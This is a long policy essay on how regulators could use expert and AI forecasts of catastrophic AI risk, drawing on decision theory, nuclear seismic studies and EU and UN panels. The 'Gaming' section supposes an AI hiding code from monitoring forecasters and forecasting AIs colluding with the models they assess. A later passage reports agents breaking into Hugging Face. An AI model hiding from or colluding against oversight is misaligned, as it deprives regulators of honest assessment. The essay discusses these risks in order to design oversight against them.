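Brian Hill, a decision theorist at the business school HEC Paris, would make the amount of caution depend on the stakes. *Confidence and decision* (2013) proposes that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it plays a role in the decision. Hill (2022) represents confidence with nested sets of probabilities, and people can be more confident in the wider sets. An official might have little confidence that the risk is exactly the panel's estimate of 1%, more that it lies between 0.4% and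 5%, and most that it lies between 0.1% and 30%. Higher stakes call for a wider set, and a simple version of the approach then assumes the worst case within that set.

Suppose the regulator uses only the median when the possible harm is $10 billion or less, the middle three estimates up to $100 billion, and the whole panel above that. Each measure below halves the risk and would pay at a probability above 2%:

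| Cost of the measure | Possible harm | Estimates used | Highest estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion | Median | 1% | Reject |
| $1 billion | $100 billion | Middle three | 5% | Adopt |
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | Whole panel | 30% | Adopt |

Under the plain cost-loss rule with a single probability, all three decisions would be the same. The confidence approach can also support much more expensive measures. If halving the $1 trillion risk cost $80 billion, the measure would be worth its cost only if the probability of the loss were above 16%. The mean and the middle three estimates are too low to justify it, but using the whole panel would justify it because of one forecast.

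Under this approach, the panel's organisers can propose which estimates belong in each set, since that depends on the evidence. Officials should decide how high the stakes must be before they use a wider set, since that is a choice about how cautious to be. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends the approach for policy under severe uncertainty and argues that it compares well with other alternatives to using a single probability.

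Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, examine how the IPCC's ratings of likelihood and confidence could feed into a decision model of this type. AI regulators who copy the idea should be careful with the word "confidence". The IPCC labelled its wider sea-level range "low confidence" because it drew on disputed methods, whereas in Hill's scheme people have more confidence in a wider range than in a narrower one.

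If a rule depends on the stakes of a decision, a company could exploit it by splitting the decision up. If the company asked to release its model to 1% of users at a time, each request would involve $10 billion of possible harm, and the regulator would approve every one based on the median forecast. The regulator should therefore judge the stakes of the whole planned release.

*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) presents a related theory in which preferences are indeterminate when confidence is too low for the stakes. This theory fits the $10 billion decision well, since two panellists' estimates favour restricting the model and three favour releasing it. Hill offers two ways to choose in such cases, one of which relies only on beliefs held with enough confidence. A regulator may also be able to put off the decision by taking cheaper measures or gathering more information.

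### Measures that pay on every estimate

Some measures are worth taking whichever panellist is right. The costs and effects in this example are invented:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Pays above | Panellists for whom it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test, with fixes | $100 million | 20% | 0.05% | Five |
| Stronger safeguards | $1 billion | 30% | 0.33% | Four |
| Restricted release | $10 billion | 50% | 2% | Two |
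| One-year halt | $200 billion | 80% | 25% | One |

The regulator can order the outside test without settling the dispute, and few panellists would object to the safeguards. It should then recalculate whether a restriction is justified, because the measures overlap. If the test and the safeguards have already removed 44% of the risk, a restriction that halves the remaining risk prevents less harm, and the threshold for a restricted release rises from 2% to 3.6%.

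A measure with other benefits may be worthwhile even if the catastrophic risk is zero. For example, stronger security at AI companies also protects their customers' data. A regulator can also check whether a measure still makes sense if AI improves more slowly than expected or if a foreign rival releases a similar model.

### What more information is worth

If each panellist is equally likely to be right, restricting the model gains $26.5 billion on average. If the regulator could find out who is right, it would restrict the model only when the true risk was 5% or 30%, and the average gain would be $31 billion. The most any test could be worth for this decision is therefore the difference, $4.5 billion.

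A real test is worth less than a perfect one. Suppose a test of the safeguards would pass the model 90% of the time if the risk is 0.1% or 0.4%, 80% if it is 1%, and 40% if it is 5%. If the test also passes the model 10% of the time when the risk is 30%, it is worthless, because restricting the model still has a slightly positive expected gain after a pass, and the regulator would restrict it whatever the result. If the test passes the model only 2% of the time when the risk is 30%, a pass justifies releasing the model, and the test is worth $2.2 billion. Regulators should pay most for tests that rarely miss a very dangerous model, even if those tests often raise false alarms about harmless ones.

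Waiting for a result also has drawbacks. They are small before a release, when only the company and its customers lose time, but once the weights are public, the information may come too late to be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute has applied a similar value-of-information analysis to questions about AI risk, which could help a regulator choose which questions to pay for.

### The risk with and without the rule

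The cost-loss rule requires two probabilities, the risk without the restriction and the risk with it. Asking forecasters how likely a disaster is if the government restricts a model, and how likely it is otherwise, can give a badly misleading answer. Suppose forecasters believe the following about a model that may or may not be unusually dangerous:

| | Dangerous model (20% chance) | Ordinary model (80% chance) |
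|---|---|---|
| Risk without a restriction | 10% | 1% |
| Risk with a restriction | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the government restricts it | 90% | 10% |

The restriction halves the risk in both cases, from 2.8% to 1.4% overall. But a restriction would be a sign that the model is dangerous. Correct forecasts of the risk would therefore be 3.6% if the government restricts the model and 1.2% if it does not, which makes the restriction appear to triple the risk.

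*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a way to avoid this error, which also occurs in the mask-mandate example. Forecasters give a separate forecast for each important circumstance, as in the columns of the table. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but perhaps feasible for AI systems. At least one company tries something like this, though no study has measured how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

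Human panels can use the baseline-and-policy method from the reciprocal-scoring experiments if the regulator describes both policies precisely. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, ran a workshop that compared forecasts with and without particular policies. The median forecast of the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% with hardware controls and 68% without them. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had low to moderate resilience. The 17-point difference concerns the number of leading developers, so it also doesn't show how much the controls would reduce any harm.

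A panel may also assume that the government will act. Suppose forecasters think a model's risk is 3% without a restriction and 1.5% with one, and are 90% sure that the regulator will restrict it. If asked only for the risk, they should answer 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 3%, or 1.65%. That is below the 2% threshold for a restriction, so the regulator does nothing and the risk remains 3%.

Asking the panel again doesn't help, because forecasters who know that the regulator follows its threshold can't give a consistent answer. If they forecast less than 2%, the regulator won't act and the risk will be 3%. If they forecast more than 2%, it will act and the risk will be 1.5%. The regulator should instead ask what the risk would be if it added nothing to the rules in force on a stated date. The same panel would then answer 3%, and the restriction would be worthwhile.

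Some LEAP panellists gave low estimates because they expected protective rules, so it is a mistake to quote their forecasts as evidence that governments need do nothing.

### Triggers based on forecasts

A regulator could decide in advance what probability will make it act. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes this approach, with forecasts from AI systems instead of a human panel. A public agency or its contractor would run several forecasting systems with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each system would estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the companies continue as planned. A dashboard would show the results, and a high enough probability would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause in development followed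 by a human audit. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

In an example question from Abaluck's plan, forecasters estimate the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by 1 June 2029, assuming that OpenAI offers a future model, GPT-7, to the general public before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The incident counts only if access to the model contributed substantially. The question lists the missing safeguards, such as identity checks for people who ask about high-risk biology, so the same systems could also answer a version in which the safeguards are present. The difference between the two forecasts would show how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Abaluck agrees that forecasts of a policy's effect are more relevant in principle, but he expects them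 to depend heavily on the policy's details, so he uses forecasts of risk to show that some action is needed.

The plan sets no threshold, and Abaluck says only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. A risk that high is a clear case for acting, but the threshold should be much lower. If a halt cost $1 trillion and halved the risk, a 10% threshold would be right only if losing everyone alive counted as a $20 trillion loss, or less than $2,500 a person.

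He also suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks. Ten independent risks of 1% each would then be reported as 1%, although the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%. It would be better to forecast that chance directly.

### Thresholds based on capabilities

Most published thresholds for frontier AI are based on what a model can do. Under "if-then commitments", for example, a company promises to adopt particular safeguards once its models have a particular ability. Abaluck objects that such abilities may be a poor guide to danger, or may become visible only after a dangerous change that nobody measured. The commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit and OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already call for estimates of future risk, but Abaluck's plan would tie a pause to a numerical estimate.

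Company thresholds can be vague too. In early 2025 Anthropic's policy called for security strong enough that attackers other than governments were "unlikely" to steal a model's weights, but it did not define "unlikely".

Capability thresholds have an important advantage, because a tester can check whether a model passes a test but nobody can check whether its risk is really 2%. A regulator can combine tests with forecasts by asking a panel in advance how much the risk would rise if a model passed each test, then announcing which results would trigger a new forecast. If the virology test in the biological-weapons study had been such a trigger, OpenAI's o3 model would have prompted a new forecast in April 2025.

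### Gaming

Companies would have strong reasons to keep their forecast risk low. Abaluck hopes they will do this by being more careful, but he expects some to hide information. He proposes audits of the records companies supply, large fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability. An AI system under development might also hide code from the forecasting systems. He doubts anyone can prevent this entirely, and he wants the forecasting systems to allow for it.

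The forecasting systems might collude with the models they assess. Abaluck would therefore use systems from several developers and keep companies from learning which ones. Few companies build the strongest models, so they might guess which systems are used. A company's model would also sometimes help decide whether a rival has to stop work, which gives the company a reason to want its model to forecast a high risk.

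Human panels have a similar weakness once their forecasts have consequences. If a five-member panel uses an arithmetic mean and a 2% threshold, one member can raise the mean to the threshold by forecasting 10%, even if everyone else forecasts zero. On a 50-member panel, that member would have to forecast 100%. The regulator should enlarge the panel and require written reasons for very high or very low forecasts, rather than switch to a median, which would ignore the minority's view.

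Triggers also make it harder to learn whether the forecasts are any good. Whenever a forecast causes a pause, nobody can score that forecast, because the question assumed the company would continue as planned. The track record would therefore consist mostly of forecasts that were too low to trigger anything. Abaluck recommends also forecasting more frequent events, such as security incidents, release dates and benchmark scores. Those forecasts can show whether access to inside information helps, but they are weaker evidence of skill at predicting disasters.

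### False alarms and swings

Frequent updates are the main attraction of a dashboard, but they also create false alarms. Suppose a model's true risk is a steady 1%, the threshold is 2%, and random error puts about two-thirds of weekly readings between 0.7% and 1.5%. Only 4% of readings would exceed the threshold, yet the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 88%. Requiring two high readings in a row would reduce that chance to about 7% if the errors were independent from week to week. They probably wouldn't be, because the same systems would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

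Real forecasts also swing with the news. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes how, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply towards the Fed ending its interest rate increases. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment has an interest in this comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The example still matters for Abaluck's plan, which would use prediction market prices as one input, because a forecasting system that follows the markets would overreact when they do.

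Setting a higher threshold for starting a restriction than for ending it would help prevent it from switching on and off repeatedly. For example, the regulator might act after two readings above 2% and lift the restriction only after eight weeks below 1%. Abaluck's plan requires a sustained fall before a pause ends but no sustained rise before one begins.

The first response to an alarming forecast should usually be a short human review instead of a pause. If a two-week review costs $200 million, a false alarm costs a fiftieth as much as it would under the $10 billion restriction. The regulator should keep the power to pause development immediately in the rare cases when two weeks would be too long. Central banks also use forecasts without tying interest rates to them automatically.

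### Whether AI forecasters are accurate enough

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. Metaculus runs a regular contest between the ten best AI forecasting bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. The average scores were:

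| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means 0.3% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a regulator should choose a few strong systems for its dashboard instead of averaging as many as possible. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in August. De Neufville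 works with one of the companies that build these agents.

The results on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are similar. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, as recently as February 2026, the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecaster score by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from July 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question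 difficulty. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, though they usually do better in teams.

On market questions, forecasters also see a recent market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of entries. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. The benchmark's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Specialised systems would probably do better because they can search for information. But no market sets a reliable price for the chance that an unreleased model will contribute to a million deaths, so a good score on questions that come with a price is weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of such risks belong on a regulator's dashboard.

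The dashboard would also depend on conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts he spoke to in November thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and the institute expects better measurements within months. Both people and AI systems are also weak at forecasting AI progress. In the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in 2026, and it solved one in September. A dashboard with the same bias would tend to give warnings too late.

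Ordinary benchmarks also hardly distinguish a forecaster who gives a rare event a 1% chance from one who gives it 0.1%, yet that difference decides whether the five-person panel's measures are worthwhile. Nor do any of these contests test whether a system can use a company's private code and research notes.

Current systems are accurate enough to forecast security incidents, test scores and release dates, but nobody has shown that regulators can rely on them to decide when to pause a company's work. A regulator could run the dashboard for a year without restricting any models because of it, and ask a human panel the same questions every quarter. Each time the dashboard crossed the threshold, staff would review the model and record whether they would have restricted it. This would show how often the dashboard raises false alarms and how far it differs from the panel, though a year would almost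 certainly be too short to show whether it can predict a disaster.

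## Who runs the panel and what legal weight its numbers carry

A regulator that wants to act on a panel's forecasts must decide who sits on the panel, who pays them, and how to use their forecasts in a decision that a company may challenge in court. The closest precedent comes from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs to know how strongly the ground could shake at a reactor site in an earthquake so rare that nobody may ever have recorded one there. Two large studies in the 1980s relied on experts' judgement and reached significantly different results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry's research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure for such studies in 1997.

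### How a SSHAC study works

The current version is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). It describes four levels of study, with more people and more debate at the higher levels. At Level 1, a small team works from existing information. At Level 2, the team also contacts the scientists behind competing models. Level 3 adds formal workshops where those scientists defend their models to the team. At Level 4, several experts or expert teams make separate assessments under a facilitator. Cost and time increase most between Levels 2 and 3. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reliable.

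Every participant has a defined role:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Proponent | Argues for a particular model and defends it |
| Resource expert | Presents data impartially, including its limits |
| Evaluator | Questions the others, weighs the models and combines them |
| Peer reviewer | Follows the study throughout and checks that the evaluators justify their choices |
| Sponsor | Pays for the study and owns the result, but stays out of the technical work |

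An evaluator who has published a model may argue for it during a workshop, but must announce the change of role and then return to judging it impartially. Some evaluators have proposed dropping their own models.

The evaluators must represent the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". The centre is their best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers the highest and lowest defensible values. They give each defensible model a weight and explain it, without counting how many scientists hold each view. They leave out models they consider indefensible instead of giving them a token weight. No test can show whether they have captured the range correctly, so confidence in the result depends on the procedure and on the peer reviewers, who end by writing a letter stating whether the study met the requirements.

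The NRC also recommends hiding some results from the evaluators. Early in a study, analysts divide each result by a reference value, so evaluators can see which assumptions matter but not whether the shaking exceeds what the plant can withstand. Members of an AI panel might be tempted to adjust their forecasts if they saw that the average was just above a trigger, so a regulator should also withhold early averages from them.

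### From the experts' curve to a reactor

The procedure is guidance, not law. The plant's owner usually pays for the study and submits it with a licence application or safety review. NRC staff may observe the workshops and should have a say in the level of study, but the NRC can still reject a study that followed every step. In March 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked every US plant to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard.

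The NRC decided in advance how to use the experts' answer. A study produces a curve that gives the yearly chance of exceeding each strength of shaking, averaged over the weighted models. Under a 2007 NRC guide, engineers read off the shaking at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 (a) and 1 in 100,000 (b). The site's design level is then

a × max(1, 0.6 × (b/a)^0.8)

If a is 0.3 g and b is 0.9 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, the design level is about 0.43 g. The NRC has already decided how rare an earthquake a reactor must survive, so the experts argue only about how likely strong shaking is. The average also reflects minority views, since a model that predicts strong shaking raises the curve in proportion to its weight.

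### Diablo Canyon

In 2015, the utility PG&E completed a Level 3 study of the faults around its Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast. The state's utility regulator had allowed PG&E in 2012 to charge customers about $64 million for seismic research at the site. Much of that budget was for surveys, which can be expensive, so the total doesn't reveal what the experts cost. After that approval, the state's Coastal Commission refused a permit for the most powerful offshore survey because of the danger to marine life.

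In 2024 the geophysicist Peter Bird, working for campaigners who want the plant closed, argued that the study had given too little weight to thrust faults beneath it. Bird put the yearly chance that an earthquake would damage a reactor core at about 1 in 700, dozens of times PG&E's estimate. Peer reviewers can confirm that the evaluators gave reasons for their weights, but they can't prove that the weights are right. Under the NRC's guidance, a small team responds to new evidence by carrying out a fresh Level 1 study, comparing it with the old one, and recommending whether to replace the old study, revise part of it or leave it alone.

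Plant operators have also complained. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at a Swiss nuclear plant, argued in 2005 that Switzerland's Level 4 study had pooled opinions without testing them against recorded earthquakes. The Swiss regulator later replaced a follow-up study's model of earthquake sources with one from the national seismological service.

A Level 3 study would take far too long for a decision about a single AI release. But nuclear operators adapt regional studies to individual sites, and an AI regulator could similarly run one thorough study of how test results relate to harm, then have a small team apply it to each new model. The regulator would have no record of catastrophic AI harm to check its study against, though, whereas earthquake scientists can check their models against long records of earthquakes.

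### The expert bodies that exist for AI

The EU's scientific panel has the strongest legal position. Its 60 members, most of them academics, took office in June 2026, and the European Commission publishes their names, biographies and declarations of interest. The panel's main power is to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel may send one to warn of a concrete risk or to report a model that seems to belong in the Act's systemic-risk category.

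The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires more than half of all panel members, or 31 of the 60, to vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to start measures or close the alert, so officials must consider the risk but don't have to act on it.

A majority vote can also hide a serious minority warning. Suppose 25 members think a model has a 10% chance of causing a major incident and 35 think the chance is 0.1%. If members vote for an alert only when their own estimate is above 2%, the alert fails, even though the average estimate is 4.2%. The 25 could still ask the Commission to demand documents from the company, because that takes only a third of the members. The regulation contains nothing about probabilities or polling, but the panel adopts its own rules of procedure in agreement with its secretariat, so it could probably start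 polling its members without a new law.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, but the panel did not exist until ten months later. In autumn 2026, panel members supplied questions for the AI Office to use when requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and mentions no alerts. A small staff would follow up on any alert. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people.

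The EU's code of practice leaves risk estimates to the companies, which report them to the AI Office but do not have to publish a probability. Signatories must also assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A company could use this rule to separate the people who check an estimate from those who want to launch the model, although both would still work for the company.

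The International AI Safety Report has no regulatory role. Its 2025 edition had 96 expert authors led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). Bommasani argues that the report should keep to summarising evidence and leave consensus-building to others. The report describes disagreement in prose. Its interim version, for example, set out differing opinions on how likely extreme risks such as AI-enabled terrorism are (Computer Weekly, *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*). As with the dissents in intelligence estimates, an official can't tell from the prose what probabilities the experts would give, or how many hold each view.

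The UN General Assembly appointed its own 40-member scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Under its mandate, the panel documents both consensus and disagreement. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents a "broad consensus" that members don't have to endorse on every point, so readers can't tell who rejected what. In September the panel published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026), a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The brief does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about it as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

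None of these bodies appears to poll its members or publish a probability of its own. Their memberships also overlap. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent bodies would be.

### Company staff and secret evidence

People who work at AI companies often see test results months before anyone else, but their employers gain or lose from the regulator's decision. This could bias them to play down the danger of their own company's model or exaggerate the danger of a rival's. The EU bars panel members from working for AI providers or having contracts with them that could affect their independence, while LEAP recruits company staff. A strict ban can also exclude some of the best outside testers, because they often work under contract to the companies whose models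 they test.

Company staff could take part as proponents or resource experts, two of the roles SSHAC defines. They would present their results, answer questions, and leave before the panel forecasts. They would still choose what to present, so the regulator needs the power to demand documents, which the European Commission has.

Giving panellists access to unreleased models improves their forecasts but risks leaks, and the panel can't fully explain a forecast that depends on secret results. The EU lets only three members, a rapporteur and two contributors, see the documents that a company gives the panel on request. The other 57 would have to rely largely on those three members' judgement when voting on an alert. A regulator could ask the three for a probability before and after they see the evidence, then publish the change. If all three raised their estimates from 1% to 5%, everyone would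 know that the results were worrying without learning what they were. But three people are a small sample, and one careless answer could mislead the rest.

### Names, pay and scores

Publishing each member's forecasts under their name would let outsiders check for conflicts of interest and see who has been right. It could also make members more reluctant to change their minds, as with the Fed's rate-setters, and those who hope to work for one of the companies they are judging might avoid forecasts that would displease it. As a compromise, an AI regulator could publish the forecasts under code numbers, as the US Survey of Professional Forecasters does, and separately list the members and their interests. On a small panel, readers might still recognise members from their written reasons, and a court could order the regulator to reveal who wrote what.

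EU panel members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so a member who prepares an alert on their own initiative is not paid for it. Regular forecasting would cost little. If all 60 members spent four days a year on it at a hypothetical rate of €600 a day, the total would be €144,000.

Some of the panelists' pay could depend on their accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two, but the regulator should not give it all to the most accurate forecaster. If everyone on a panel believes 10%, a forecaster competing for a single prize has a better chance of winning by answering 2% or 30% than by matching the others. Paying each forecaster according to their own score avoids this. Experts with established reputations may refuse to be graded, and the regulator would have to decide whether their knowledge is worth having without a record of their accuracy.

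The Commission also decides whether to renew members' two-year terms, which gives them a reason to avoid displeasing it. Longer, non-renewable terms would remove that pressure, but the panel would lose forecasters just as their track records became informative.

### Publishing the spread and making the decision

Publishing the spread of forecasts with the reasons behind it shows that officials considered the other side. A company's lawyers may quote the lowest forecast, but a company that sues may obtain the forecasts anyway, and hiding the spread looks worse than explaining it. The regulator may have to withhold some answers until after a decision if publishing them earlier would reveal secret test results or move share prices.

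Separating forecasters from the officials who decide makes it harder for either group to adjust the numbers to fit a decision. The UN panel's mandate follows this principle, since its members are meant to stay relevant to policy without prescribing it. Individual members can still campaign, as Bengio did at the UN Security Council in September when he called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Under SSHAC, someone with a public position would count as a proponent, at least while they argue for it.

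Forecasts become useless when forecasters are too separate from decision-makers, as the American intelligence agencies' experience with their prediction market shows. In the EU, panel members both raise alerts and advise on the response, because the panel's secretariat appoints three of them as advisers after an alert. They will know the evidence well but may be inclined to defend the alert they voted for. It would be better to choose advisers who did not draft it. The officials who will sign the decision should not see individual answers until the panel has finished, but they can watch the discussion, as NRC staff do.

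### American courts

US federal courts usually ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how it supports their choice. Courts judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so a regulator should record the panel's answers and how it interpreted them before announcing its decision.

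Judges are reluctant to second-guess scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that buried nuclear waste would never leak, because the agency was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". The agency had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained why the assumption was reasonable for its purpose. A regulator that published only the panel's median forecast could not show that it had done the same.

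The most useful precedent on probabilities is the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The workplace safety agency had lowered the legal limit for benzene, which causes cancer, without finding that exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk, so the Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion said, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of death is plainly insignificant and that a reasonable person might consider one in a thousand significant. It did not require the agency to calculate the exact probability, and it allowed cautious assumptions backed by a body of reputable scientific thought. By that reasoning, a regulator could rely on the higher forecasts in its panel if those forecasters gave scientific reasons. Only four justices supported the opinion, and it interpreted a single statute, so other laws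 may require more or less.

Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. A panel can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but it can't settle whether that chance is "material" under a law like California's. The attorney general would enforce California's law by suing in state court, where the panel's forecast would be evidence that the company could challenge.

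Forecasts would carry the least weight in court under export controls, which the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. A company could still argue that the government had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but probably not that it had misjudged the risk.

### European courts and hypothetical risk

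The EU's courts let its institutions act before anyone has proved that a danger is real, but not against a purely hypothetical one. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Its own scientific committee had concluded that there was no immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued and lost. The court held that the ban had scientific support and wasn't based on mere conjecture. The evidence included a study in which resistance passed between bacteria in live rats.

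For AI, the distinction would probably depend on the reasons given for a probability. If a panel gave a 1% chance of mass deaths without explanation, its forecast might be only conjecture, however many experts agreed. The same 1% would be much stronger if the panel could cite a model that had helped novices with laboratory work, safeguards that testers had bypassed, and the steps that remained for an attacker. Officials still could not impose safeguards under Article 93 of the AI Act on the basis of a forecast alone, because the article requires an evaluation first.

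The *Pfizer* court also expected scientific advice to be excellent, independent and transparent, which makes the choice of panel members legally important. It allowed officials to depart from the advice only for reasons of comparable scientific quality. It left decisions about how much risk is acceptable to political institutions, because scientists on a committee have no democratic mandate.

EU judges can review a fine under the AI Act in full and change the amount. On complex technical questions, they look mainly for obvious errors, but they also check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent. If the Commission restricted a model despite a low median from its own panel, it would therefore need to explain which of the higher forecasts it believed and why. If it allowed a release despite a high median, it would owe the public a similar explanation, but outsiders would find it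 much harder to challenge that decision in court.
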